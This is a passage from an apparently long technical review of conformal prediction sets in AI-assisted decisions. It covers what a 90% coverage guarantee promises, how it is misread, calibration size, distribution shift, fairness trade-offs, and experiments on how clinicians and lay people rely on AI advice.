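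This result compares numbers of answers rather than rates, and most sets contain the right label. Suppose people give 1,000 answers using sets with 90% coverage. If they answered correctly on half of the 100 sets that lack the right label, they would have 50 successes. If they answered wrongly on 6% of the 900 sets that contain it, they would have 54 failures. People could therefore produce the same result while being quite good at spotting misleading sets, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the figure of 93%.

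### Why people trusted the model that deferred

People trusted the model more when it sometimes gave no answer (an average rating of 8.00, compared with 6.87). One possible reason is that the D-CP group never saw a set without the right answer. But the other group rated its misleading sets as useful and mostly answered from them, so most of them probably didn't notice that the right answer was missing.

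The shorter sets are a more likely reason. For a picture of a cockroach, the ordinary set was cockroach, spider, rocket, lizard and otter, while the D-CP set was just cockroach. Someone who recognizes the insect will probably think less of a model that also suggests a rocket. On the 12 pictures where both sets contained the right answer, people rated the D-CP sets 7.93 for usefulness and the ordinary sets 6.19.

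The deferral message may have helped too. It acknowledged uncertainty and described deferring as a way to protect the reader from bad suggestions, which could make the model seem honest and well-intentioned. The experiment changed the sets and the message together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Comparing this message with a neutral one, such as "no prediction available", while keeping the sets the same would help separate their effects.

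On these 15 pictures, the extra trust was reasonable, because every set D-CP showed contained the right answer. In normal use, about one in ten of its sets would leave it out. Someone who has read that the classifier holds back doubtful suggestions might assume the remaining ones are safe and check them less. We can't tell from this experiment whether this happens, because nobody in the D-CP group saw a set without the right answer.

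## What does a stated coverage of 90% promise, and how is it misread?

In the deferral experiment by Babbar and colleagues, participants read above each set that the classifier was "90% sure" the set contained the true answer. Conformal prediction does not justify that claim about a single picture. It guarantees only that, on average, at least 90% of sets would contain the right answer if we repeatedly drew both the calibration data and a new picture at random.

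Average coverage can be far from the chance that a particular set contains the right answer, as with the blurred wildlife photograph from the worked example. That chance was zero with a target of 80%, because the set was empty, and 100% with a target of 90%, because the set listed all four animals. A display showing "80% sure" or "90% sure" would have misstated the chance for this photograph at either target.

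A more accurate sentence would be "About nine in ten of the lists from this system contain the right answer." Even this can be wrong if there were too few calibration cases or new cases differ from them. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives both problems, and lower coverage in some subgroups, as reasons to interpret the guarantee with care.

### Easy and hard cases

Suppose that 80% of a model's cases are easy, with 95% coverage, and 20% are hard, with 70% coverage. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. In 1,000 cases, this gives:

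| | Cases | Right answer in the set | Right answer missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Hard | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The hard cases are a fifth of the total but account for 60 of the 100 misses. A person who reads 90% as the chance for each case underestimates coverage by 5 percentage points on easy cases and overestimates it by 20 on hard ones. She is also likely to need the model most on the hard cases. If she consults the sets only for those, they will contain the right answer 70% of the time.

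The same pattern appears in real medical data. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, built conformal sets for photographs of seven skin conditions. The sets met their coverage target overall, but they exceeded it for ordinary moles and fell short for the other six conditions, including melanoma, for which a doctor would presumably want higher coverage than for moles.

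Coverage can also vary with the length of the set. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a test with two possible answers, such as benign and malignant, and a 90% target. One model might give a single right answer to 80% of patients, a single wrong answer to 10% and both answers to the remaining 10%. Another might give both answers to 90% of patients and a single wrong answer to the other 10%. Both models have 90% coverage, but the first model's single answers are right 89% of the time and the second's are always wrong. The second model is an extreme case, and on the skin photographs, one-answer sets were right more often than the target, but the guarantee does not ensure this. A person who takes a one-answer set as a sign of certainty is relying on how well the classifier ranks cases by uncertainty.

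### Why no method can promise 90% for every case

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) cites several proofs that no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage for each case separately without further assumptions about the data. A new photograph is almost never identical to one in the calibration data, so those data can't rule out any answer for it. To guarantee 90% coverage for that exact photograph whatever it shows, a method would have to list fox at least 90% of the time in case it shows a fox, and do the same for every other animal. It could list every animal 90% of the time and none the other 10%, but such lists, which *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) calls degenerate, would give the reader no information about the photograph.

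The proofs do allow separate guarantees for a few broad kinds of case. The usual method, Mondrian conformal prediction, splits the calibration data into groups chosen in advance and computes a threshold for each. In the example above, it would shorten the sets for easy cases and lengthen them for hard ones, so that coverage was 90% for each group. Each group needs enough labelled cases, and Mehrtens and colleagues point out that these may be difficult to collect for rare diseases, or for combinations of disease, sex and skin colour.

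Coverage can also be equal between groups overall but unequal within subgroups. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of sets that cover women and men equally overall but unequally within particular occupations. Their method adjusts the scores within each occupation so that the sets leave out more answers for whichever gender has higher coverage and fewer for the other, while keeping the overall guarantee for both women and men. They also derive a limit on how far any method can narrow the gaps within occupations while keeping coverage equal overall.

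Kaur and colleagues look for the cases that ordinary sets are likely to miss. They found that these sets miss most often when the classifier is confident and wrong. Such misses are especially likely to mislead people, because a confident classifier tends to produce a short set. To find these cases, they use a "trust score", which has nothing to do with how much a person trusts the model. It compares the new case with the training data:

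trust score = (distance to the nearest case of any other class) / (distance to the nearest case of the predicted class).

If the classifier predicts a fox but the photograph is closer to a known dog than to any known fox, the trust score is below 1 and the prediction is suspect. The method then aims for 90% coverage within each band of confidence and trust score. It generally made coverage more even on four large image collections. On photographs of skin conditions, it made coverage more even across skin types without using any record of skin type. The 90% is still an average within each band, so a person looking at one photograph can't treat it as the chance that the set for that photograph contains the right label. Designers can use the software that accompanies *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) to check how close a method comes to case-by-case coverage.

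### Calibrating once on limited data

The usual guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration data. A hospital would probably calibrate a model once and use the same threshold for thousands of patients. If the calibration cases happened to be unusually easy, the threshold would be too strict, and the sets would leave out the correct answer too often until someone recalibrated the model.

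Statisticians can calculate how large this effect is. Suppose the n calibration cases are independent draws from the same source as the new cases, and no scores are tied. Once the calibration data are fixed, the true coverage C of the resulting sets is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1:

C ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down. C is the share of all possible cases whose score is no higher than the threshold, which is the calibration score in position n + 1 − l. Each calibration score is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the whole population, and this Beta distribution describes where the one in that position falls. Its standard deviation is √[l(n + 1 − l) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))]. For a target of 90%, the formula gives:

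| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that true coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 17.6% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | below 0.01% |

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) warns that the average guarantee can create an "unwarranted sense of safety" in medicine. Because the guarantee holds for calibration data of any size, doctors may conclude that the size doesn't matter. The team trained a classifier to recognize nine tissue types in images from colon samples, then calibrated it many times on separate small batches. With 10 images per batch, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below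 85%. With 200, this shortfall disappeared.

No one appears to have published a reply. The mathematics is hard to dispute, and the 19% is very close to what the formula predicts. It is less clear how common the problem is. Kladny and colleagues argue that labelled medical data are often scarce, but they don't count how many medical projects calibrate on so few cases.

They also argue that guarantees for a single calibration become useful only with very large amounts of data, which seems too pessimistic. With 100 calibration cases, true coverage is at least 85% with a probability of 94.5%, which may be enough for some purposes. The usual rule for 100 cases sets the threshold at the 91st lowest score, and true coverage then reaches 90% only about 55% of the time. A designer can raise that to 94% by using the 95th lowest score, but the sets will be longer. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for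 Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) develops a guarantee for the coverage of a single calibrated model, mainly for engineering. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* instead uses full conformal prediction, which avoids setting labelled cases aside for calibration.

Babbar and colleagues cite advice from Angelopoulos and Bates that 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. But if a designer splits those cases evenly among ten groups, each group has only 100, and the standard deviation of coverage within each group is 3 percentage points instead of 1. Deferral also reduces the number of usable cases. Babbar and colleagues estimate that a model that defers on 20% of cases needs about 25% more calibration data to keep coverage equally stable.

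A hospital that checks coverage on its own patients also has to allow for random variation in the result. With 100 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a result of 84% would not be strong evidence that anything was wrong.

### When the cases change

Even a change in the mix of easy and hard cases can break the guarantee. In the example above, suppose the model is used at a specialist clinic where half the cases are hard. Coverage stays at 95% for easy cases and 70% for hard ones, but the average falls from 90% to 82.5%.

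Mehrtens and colleagues tested both kinds of change with tissue images from five clinics. They trained a tumour classifier on images from three of the clinics, and its prediction sets fell short of their target coverage on images from the other two. Coverage also fell short on images from the original clinics when the team changed how common tumours were. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage there. The remedy is fairly simple, but each new clinic would first have to label its own cases, and someone would have to notice that the cases had changed.

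*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Five models for detecting chronic kidney disease, trained and calibrated on patients from a hospital in India, had coverage between 80% and 98% on other patients from the same dataset. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, coverage fell to between 21% and 25%, against a target of 90%.

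This test was artificially severe. The Boston records lacked 7 of the 24 measurements the models used, so Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from the Indian data. The share of patients with the disease was also lower, at 24% instead of 62.5%. A hospital would have good reason not to use a model under these conditions, so the figures don't show how far coverage would fall in ordinary use.

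Set length is more informative. Sets grew much longer on corrupted ImageNet photographs, which gave people a sign that the model was doing poorly. There was no such sign with the kidney models. One of them returned exactly one answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them. The same share of patients had the disease, as we would expect if the model had diagnosed it in everyone. A doctor would have seen short, apparently confident sets with a stated coverage of 90%.

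### Misreadings in published work

Specialists also describe coverage in ways that invite a case-by-case reading. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a patient, John Smith, whose prediction set is {B, D} at a 95% confidence level, which they take to mean that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". That probability applies to a randomly chosen patient before anyone has seen his set. Once the doctor sees {B, D}, she needs to know how often that particular set is right, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

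The coverage of a particular set can be close to the overall coverage. In the invented clinic with 120 patients, overall coverage was 95%, and the sets {A}, {A, B} and {B, C} contained the right diagnosis for 93%, 98% and 94% of the patients who received them. John Smith's doctor would be only slightly off in assuming 95% for his set. But in the two-answer example from Mehrtens and colleagues, assuming that the overall coverage applies to every set could lead a doctor to accept single answers that were always wrong.

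Hullman and colleagues cite papers by Banerji and colleagues and by Garcia-Galindo and colleagues as further examples of misreading. Kladny and colleagues criticize careless readings of the guarantee, but even they write in their introduction that it holds "for any new patient case", which a doctor could easily take to mean each patient separately.

Another mistake is to blame the model when coverage falls short. Eniolade attributes one model's 80.3% coverage on the Indian test patients to its poorly calibrated probabilities, but poor probabilities should make the sets longer without lowering average coverage. With 60 calibration cases and 61 test cases, the standard deviation of observed coverage is about 5 points, so the shortfall could well be chance.

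No published experiment appears to have directly tested how lay people or experts understand a coverage figure. The nearest evidence concerns confidence intervals, which have a similar guarantee about averages. Hullman and colleagues point to studies of how people interpret these intervals, and *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) warns that inexperienced users may misinterpret coverage in similar ways. People in the deferral experiment were about as confident with misleading sets as with good ones, perhaps because they took "90% sure" literally for each picture or because they failed to recognize the pictures. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing people easy and hard pictures with the same coverage figure and asking how likely each set is to contain the right answer. People who answered 90% every time would be treating the average as a fact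 about each case.

### Equal coverage can widen the gap between groups

Calibrating each group separately makes the coverage figure more accurate for each group, and many researchers have treated equal coverage as a standard of fairness. The follow-up experiment by Cresswell and colleagues tested whether equal coverage leads to fairer decisions. Participants named occupations and emotions. Some saw ordinary conformal sets, and others saw sets calibrated separately by the age or gender of the person pictured, described or heard.

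The team estimated how much the sets changed the odds of a right answer for each group, compared with no help, and divided the largest of these odds ratios by the smallest. For example, sets calibrated by age multiplied the odds by 1.37 for photographs of people who looked under 25 and by 0.91 for people who looked over 65. The table lists the gap in benefit as 51% because 1.37 is 51% higher than 0.91.

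| Task | Type of set | Largest gap in coverage | Largest gap in average set size | Gap in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | Ordinary | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 26% |
| | Equal coverage | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 51% |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | Ordinary | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 12% |
| | Equal coverage | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 33% |
| Emotion from a voice, by gender | Ordinary | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1% |
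| | Equal coverage | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 28% |

Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal on all three tasks. The figure of 0.91 suggests that sets calibrated by age made people worse at naming older people's occupations than they would have been without help, although this could be due to chance.

Cresswell and colleagues attribute the wider gaps to set size. Ordinary sets tend to cover easy groups more than 90% of the time and hard groups less. To bring both to 90%, the method has to add answers to the hard group's sets and remove some from the easy group's. The easy group's shorter sets are more helpful, while people working on the hard group have more wrong answers to choose from. The hard group's sets also contain the right answer more often, which should help, but the results suggest that the extra length often cancels this out.

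The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The team didn't report a direct test of whether equal coverage widened the gap in benefit, and relied instead on the gap being wider in all three tasks. That would happen one time in eight if equalising coverage made no difference. The gap is also measured between the most and least helped groups, so chance differences tend to inflate it.

The experiment also included sets designed to have a chosen average length. On the biographies, these sets were almost equally long for women and men, with a difference of 0.01, but the gap in benefit was still about 34%, so set size can't be the whole explanation.

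Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) later extended the comparison in *Beyond Procedure* by replacing the people with language models. They compared five conformal methods on four tasks. On every task, benefits tended to be less equal under methods with more equal coverage and more equal under methods with more equal set sizes. Ordinary and equal-coverage sets ranked in the same order as they had with people, but the gaps in benefit were very different in size. With equal coverage, the gap on the voice task was 79% for language models and 28% for people, while on the biographies it was 8% for language models and 33% for people. These simulations can help researchers decide which methods to test on people, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect on people would be.

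Both teams recommend equalising set sizes instead of coverage. This could make a single coverage figure more misleading, because coverage for the harder group would usually be lower than the displayed average. In the photograph task, ordinary sets were more similar in size across age groups than equal-coverage sets were, but their coverage differed by 11 points. A person who trusted the average would have relied too much on the sets for the least covered group. A designer who equalises set sizes should report coverage separately for each group if there are enough calibration cases to estimate it.

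## Do the findings hold for clinicians and for language models?

The most direct evidence about clinicians comes from an experiment with 62 cardiologists, who read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) more accurately when the advice they saw was a set of diagnoses rather than a single one. Different heart conditions can produce similar traces. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave one group of cardiologists single diagnoses and the other group sets, and also tested written explanations. The researchers simulated the AI system that participants seemed to be using, a method called a Wizard-of-Oz study.

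Prediction sets helped most with complex cases (d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (d = 0.67). Adding explanations that fitted the case improved accuracy further (d = 0.62). These are medium to fairly large effects, but the true effects could be much smaller or larger. If each group had 31 people and 0.53 compares their average scores, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 1.

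The pattern matches the experiments with lay people, in which sets were most useful on hard cases. But some of the gain may come from higher coverage, as with the hard corrupted ImageNet pictures. Folgado and colleagues set out to measure accuracy, and their abstract gives no figures for trust or reliance. Cardiologists could be more accurate overall and still follow sets that omit the right diagnosis too readily.

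### Ruling conditions in and out

Jessica Hullman (2024) writes in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* that prediction sets appeal to medical researchers because they resemble a differential diagnosis, a doctor's list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and because they can help rule critical conditions in or out. The familiar format might lead doctors to trust the sets regardless of their quality.

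*Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with four clinicians from one large hospital system, in which both uses came up. Ruling out matters when a patient may have had a stroke. The usual treatment is a drug that breaks up clots but worsens bleeding in the brain, so doctors first order a scan to exclude a bleed. Ruling in matters in a crowded emergency department, where staff want to find the patients with critical conditions and send the healthy ones home.

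A doctor can't safely rule out a condition just because a model's average coverage is high. Suppose that 5% of scanned patients have a bleed and 95% have a clot. A model that returns {clot} for everyone has 95% coverage but misses every bleed. A doctor who took the missing diagnosis as ruled out would give the drug to the patients with a bleed, whom it could kill. She needs coverage calibrated separately for patients who have a bleed.

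Lu and colleagues tested several kinds of prediction sets on about 16,600 photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant. No doctors used the sets in these tests. For ruling in malignant conditions, they counted how often the sets for malignant cases contained the right condition. For ruling them out, they counted how often the sets for the other cases contained no malignant condition. The second count shows how many patients without cancer would be correctly cleared, but not how many patients with cancer would be cleared by mistake.

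In the interviews, one radiologist wanted labels such as "highly confident" and "uncertain" rather than figures such as 83% or 87%. Two of the other doctors suggested hiding low-confidence predictions in some situations, which amounts to deferral. A label is easier to read than a coverage figure, but "highly confident" is open to the same misreading as "90% sure". Four interviews are enough to suggest designs to test, but not to show how a display would affect trust.

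### Sets that add unlikely answers

A prediction set can contain the right answer and still look wrong to an expert. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction sets with the labels that four specialists each gave to the same 438 image tiles. The tiles came from cervical smears taken at a hospital in rural Kenya, and the possible labels were normal, mildly abnormal, severely abnormal and artefact. The team tested three conformal methods on three models.

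The sets usually contained at least one label that a specialist had chosen, but they often included labels that none of the four specialists had chosen, and they did not reflect the specialists' disagreements. Hagos and colleagues conclude that checking coverage alone makes the sets look better than they are. The sets were better at marking ambiguous tiles than at detecting out-of-distribution ones, so a doctor can't rely on a long set to indicate that an image is unlike the model's training images.

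The tiles also illustrate the problem with ruling out. Only 39 of the 438 were severely abnormal, so sets could have missed all of them and still had 91% coverage.

Hagos and colleagues studied the sets, not how people use them, so the effect on trust has to be inferred. A specialist who sees an absurd label may dismiss a set that contains the right answer, which would be underreliance. A less experienced reader may take the same label seriously and choose it, and coverage would be the same in both cases.

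### How physicians respond to wrong advice

Two recent medical studies measured what happens when AI advice is wrong. Neither tested prediction sets, but both help show whether professional training protects people from overreliance.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

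| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on those three cases was about 23 points. Some of this gap is not overreliance, because the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without AI. Physicians who ignored a wrong recommendation would still score lower than those helped by a correct one. The trial also used far more errors than anyone would accept in a working system, so it measures how vulnerable physicians are to errors, not how often they would be misled in practice.

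The larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In its first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, similar pictures, or an explanation written by a language model.

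| Added to the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, written explanations still had the largest overall benefit, at 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, although this difference was not significant. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written explanations would do worse than the answer alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

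A classifier made the diagnoses, and the researchers instructed a separate language model, GPT-4V, to write an explanation justifying each one, right or wrong. An assistant that explains its own diagnosis might be less convincing when the diagnosis is wrong, because it could detect that the evidence is weak.

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin conditions from photographs. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but only 11.5% of their first choices were right without AI, so they had few right answers to lose. The lay people were right about 70% of the time and had much more room to get worse. The physicians' result therefore may not mean that experience protects people, although Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, calls expertise a "firewall".

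The team also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was. This definition doesn't separate following the AI from a lack of skill, because a student who rejects wrong advice and then names a different wrong disease also counts as deferential.

Professionals who are usually right can become much less accurate when an AI system's suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

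In the dermatology study, physicians could list up to three diagnoses, so they were making small sets of their own. With AI help, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time and included it anywhere on the list about 60% of the time. They apparently often added the AI's answer without putting it first. Listing several answers may let a doctor use advice without fully committing to it, although someone eventually has to choose a treatment.

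Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own judgement. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment. Among physicians who were given written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share classed as deferential by 19 percentage points. That is a difference of about four people, because each of the eight versions of the experiment had only around 19 physicians.

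### Conformal sets for multiple-choice questions

Conformal prediction is easiest to apply to language models when the question has a fixed list of options. Many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities. Yang and Liu (2025) work around this in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* by asking the model the same question 20 times, with some randomness in its answers, and using the share of times it chooses each option in place of a softmax value. The rest of the procedure is the same as for pictures.

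Suppose the model answers B 13 times, C five times and A twice. Their shares are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, and D's is 0. If the calibration questions give a threshold of 0.8, an option needs a share of at least 0.2 to be included, so the set is {B, C}.

This works only if the model's answers vary when it is unsure. Suppose a model always repeats the same answer to a question and is right on 85% of questions. With a target coverage of 80%, every set contains just that answer. With a target of 90%, the right answer has a share of zero on more calibration questions than the target allows, so the threshold rises to 1 and every set contains every option. The sets meet both coverage targets, but at each target they are the same size for easy and hard questions.

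Yang and Liu tested six fairly small open models on four collections of questions, including two from medicine. On average, the prediction sets missed the right answer no more often than the chosen error rate allowed, and better models reached the same coverage with smaller sets. These results describe only the sets, because no one used them to answer questions.

### Several answers from a chat assistant

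A person who asks a chat assistant what could be causing a rash may get a list that looks like a prediction set. But the model doesn't choose from a fixed list of options, and two differently worded answers may name the same disease. The number of answers depends on the request or on how the model tends to respond, so the list is closer to a top-k display. Usually no one has measured how often such lists contain the right answer. Yang and Liu mention methods that sample answers from a model until the collection is likely to include an acceptable one, but these require calibration questions and a rule for deciding which answers are acceptable.

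The assistant also argues for its answers. A conformal set for a rash might be three bare names, whereas an assistant typically adds a fluent paragraph about each. The dermatology results suggest that these explanations would make a wrong answer more attractive to lay people. The effect of several well-argued answers is less clear. People might find weaknesses in the arguments by comparing them, or they might settle on the first answer, as they tended to do when GPT-5-mini offered two explained answers.

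### Advice from several AIs

People can also get several answers by consulting several systems. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 260 people in Japan to make 50 yes-or-no predictions each, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on the group, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. The AIs were simple decision trees, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

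Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income, and the median rose from 64% to 68% on dating. There was no significant difference on reoffending, and five advisers were no better than three on any task.

Whether the advisers agreed had a much larger effect on reliance. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority answer of a panel of three.

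| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Kept own answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| | Split | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| | Split | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| | Split | 37% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser made people much better at keeping a right answer but much worse at correcting a wrong one. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as overreliance. The figures only partly support this. People who first disagreed with a unanimous panel about income ended up right 57% of the time, compared with 51% for a split panel, so following unanimous panels more often did not leave them worse off overall.

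A unanimous panel on a yes-or-no question looks much like a prediction set with one answer, and a split panel looks like a set with both. So the experiment gives some reason to expect that people will rarely question one-answer sets. The comparison is loose, because a split panel also shows which answer has more support, and a panel has no coverage guarantee. Agreement can also be weak evidence if the advisers learned from the same data and share the same mistakes.

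### What stronger models change

No experiment appears to have tested how people's reliance on prediction sets changes as models become much more accurate, so the likely effects are a matter of inference. The first concerns the length of the sets. At a fixed coverage, a better model shortens the sets without making misses rarer. Here is an invented example with two models, both calibrated to 98% coverage and used on 1,000 cases:

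| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sets with one answer | 300 | 900 |
| Of these, wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Sets with several answers | 700 | 100 |
| Of these, missing the right answer | 16 | 5 |

Both models miss the right answer 20 times. Most of the weaker model's misses occur in longer sets, which at least signal uncertainty, while 15 of the stronger model's 20 are single wrong answers that look certain. If the designer kept a 90% target for a model whose top answer is right 95% of the time, no set would need more than one answer, and the display would differ little from top-1.

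The designer could instead use the improvement to make misses rarer by raising coverage. At 99.9% coverage, someone who handles 50 cases a day would meet a misleading set about once in four weeks, and so would have little practice in recognizing one and little reason to expect it. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which may have made them less vigilant. But every radiologist saw those ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether this made a difference.

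Relying more on a better model is often sensible. If checking a set is just worth the effort when one in 20 is misleading, then at one in 1,000 it is worth the effort only if a mistake does 50 times as much harm. People could reasonably stop checking sets that name objects in photographs, but they probably should keep checking when the diagnosis could be a bleed in the brain, where growing careless after a long run of right answers could do the most harm. An experimenter could test whether such a run makes people less careful by showing two groups the same few misleading sets, one group after many earlier misses and the other after almost none, and comparing how often each group rejects them.

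## Should people be allowed to answer outside the set?

In the largest experiment on prediction sets, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could also answer outside it. But they saw the same pictures as the model, and the sets contained the right answer as often as they were designed to. The same restriction could work much worse for a doctor who knows something the model doesn't, or whose model produces sets that miss the right answer more often than intended.

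A strict system offers only the labels in the set, and the person must pick one. A lenient system shows the same set but accepts any answer. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed the strict rule because most decision aids work only if people know when to trust them, and researchers have found no dependable way to ensure that. The experiments on trust, deferral and accuracy described earlier all used lenient systems.

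In a strict system, everyone answers from the set (an adoption rate of 100%), so nobody has to judge when to leave it. The designer sets the error rate and so decides in advance how far everyone will rely on the model.

### Tuning the error rate to the person

With a strict system, a person is right only if the set contains the right answer and she picks it. Higher coverage makes the first more likely, but it also lengthens the sets, which makes the second less likely. Here are invented figures for someone who is right 76% of the time alone:

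| Coverage | Right when the set contains the right answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (every label shown) | 76% | 76.0% |
| 99% | 84% | 83.2% |
| 95% | 92% | 87.4% |
| 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 98% | 78.4% |

She does best with an error rate of 5%. Her accuracy can never exceed the coverage.

To estimate the middle column, Straitouri and colleagues start from the answers people give without help. Suppose a person who sees a wolf answers "wolf" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%. If the set is {wolf, fox}, the method assumes she keeps the six-to-one ratio between those two answers, so she would be right 86% of the time. In simulations based on real people's unaided answers, the best error rate cut mistakes by about 80% compared with working alone.

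*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* replaces this model of the person with answers from real users. With n calibration cases there are only n different thresholds, but testing each one on many people would be slow. The paper shortens the search by assuming counterfactual monotonicity, which means that a person who picks the right answer from a set would still have picked it if some wrong answers had been removed, and a person who fails to pick it from a set that contains it would still have failed if more wrong answers had been added.

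Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and a person sees the set {fox, dog, wolf}. Her answer also tells us how she would have done with other sets:

| Possible set | If she answers "dog" | If she answers "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| fox | Wrong | Wrong |
| fox, dog | Right | Unknown |
| fox, dog, wolf | Right (observed) | Wrong (observed) |
| fox, dog, wolf, cat | Unknown | Wrong |

If the search always tries the middle of the remaining thresholds, each answer determines the result for about half of them. With 120 calibration cases, about seven answers give one result for every threshold.

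No experiment can verify this assumption directly, because nobody can see the same picture for the first time twice. Researchers can test a weaker version, interventional monotonicity, under which people are on average at least as accurate with a smaller set that contains the right answer. The earlier comparison of pictures of similar difficulty supports the weaker version, except on very easy pictures. Individuals could still violate the stronger one, for example if an extra lookalike in the set made someone look again and notice that her first choice was wrong. When the team scrambled the results for every picture to create such violations, the search still found an error rate that gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

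### Strict sets against lenient ones

The paper compared the two versions in an experiment in which 2,751 people labelled 1,200 distorted photographs. In the lenient version, the instructions encouraged people to answer from the set but did not require it. The team collected answers for every set the classifier could produce for each photograph, which let it calculate people's accuracy at any error rate. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

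The strict version was more accurate at all error rates where the system worked well. The paper plots the two accuracies but doesn't give their numerical values. At very high error rates the two versions converged, because many sets were empty, and in both versions people could choose from all 16 labels when the set was empty.

The paper explains this with the comparison described earlier, between right answers given when the set missed them and wrong answers given when the set was good. But the wrong answers include labels that people picked from the set, which a strict system would not have prevented. Freedom costs a right answer only when someone leaves a good set from which she would have chosen correctly. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

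| | 90% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that contain the right answer | 900 | 700 |
| Right answers lost by leaving these sets | 60 | 47 |
| Sets that miss the right answer | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers gained by leaving these sets | 40 | 120 |
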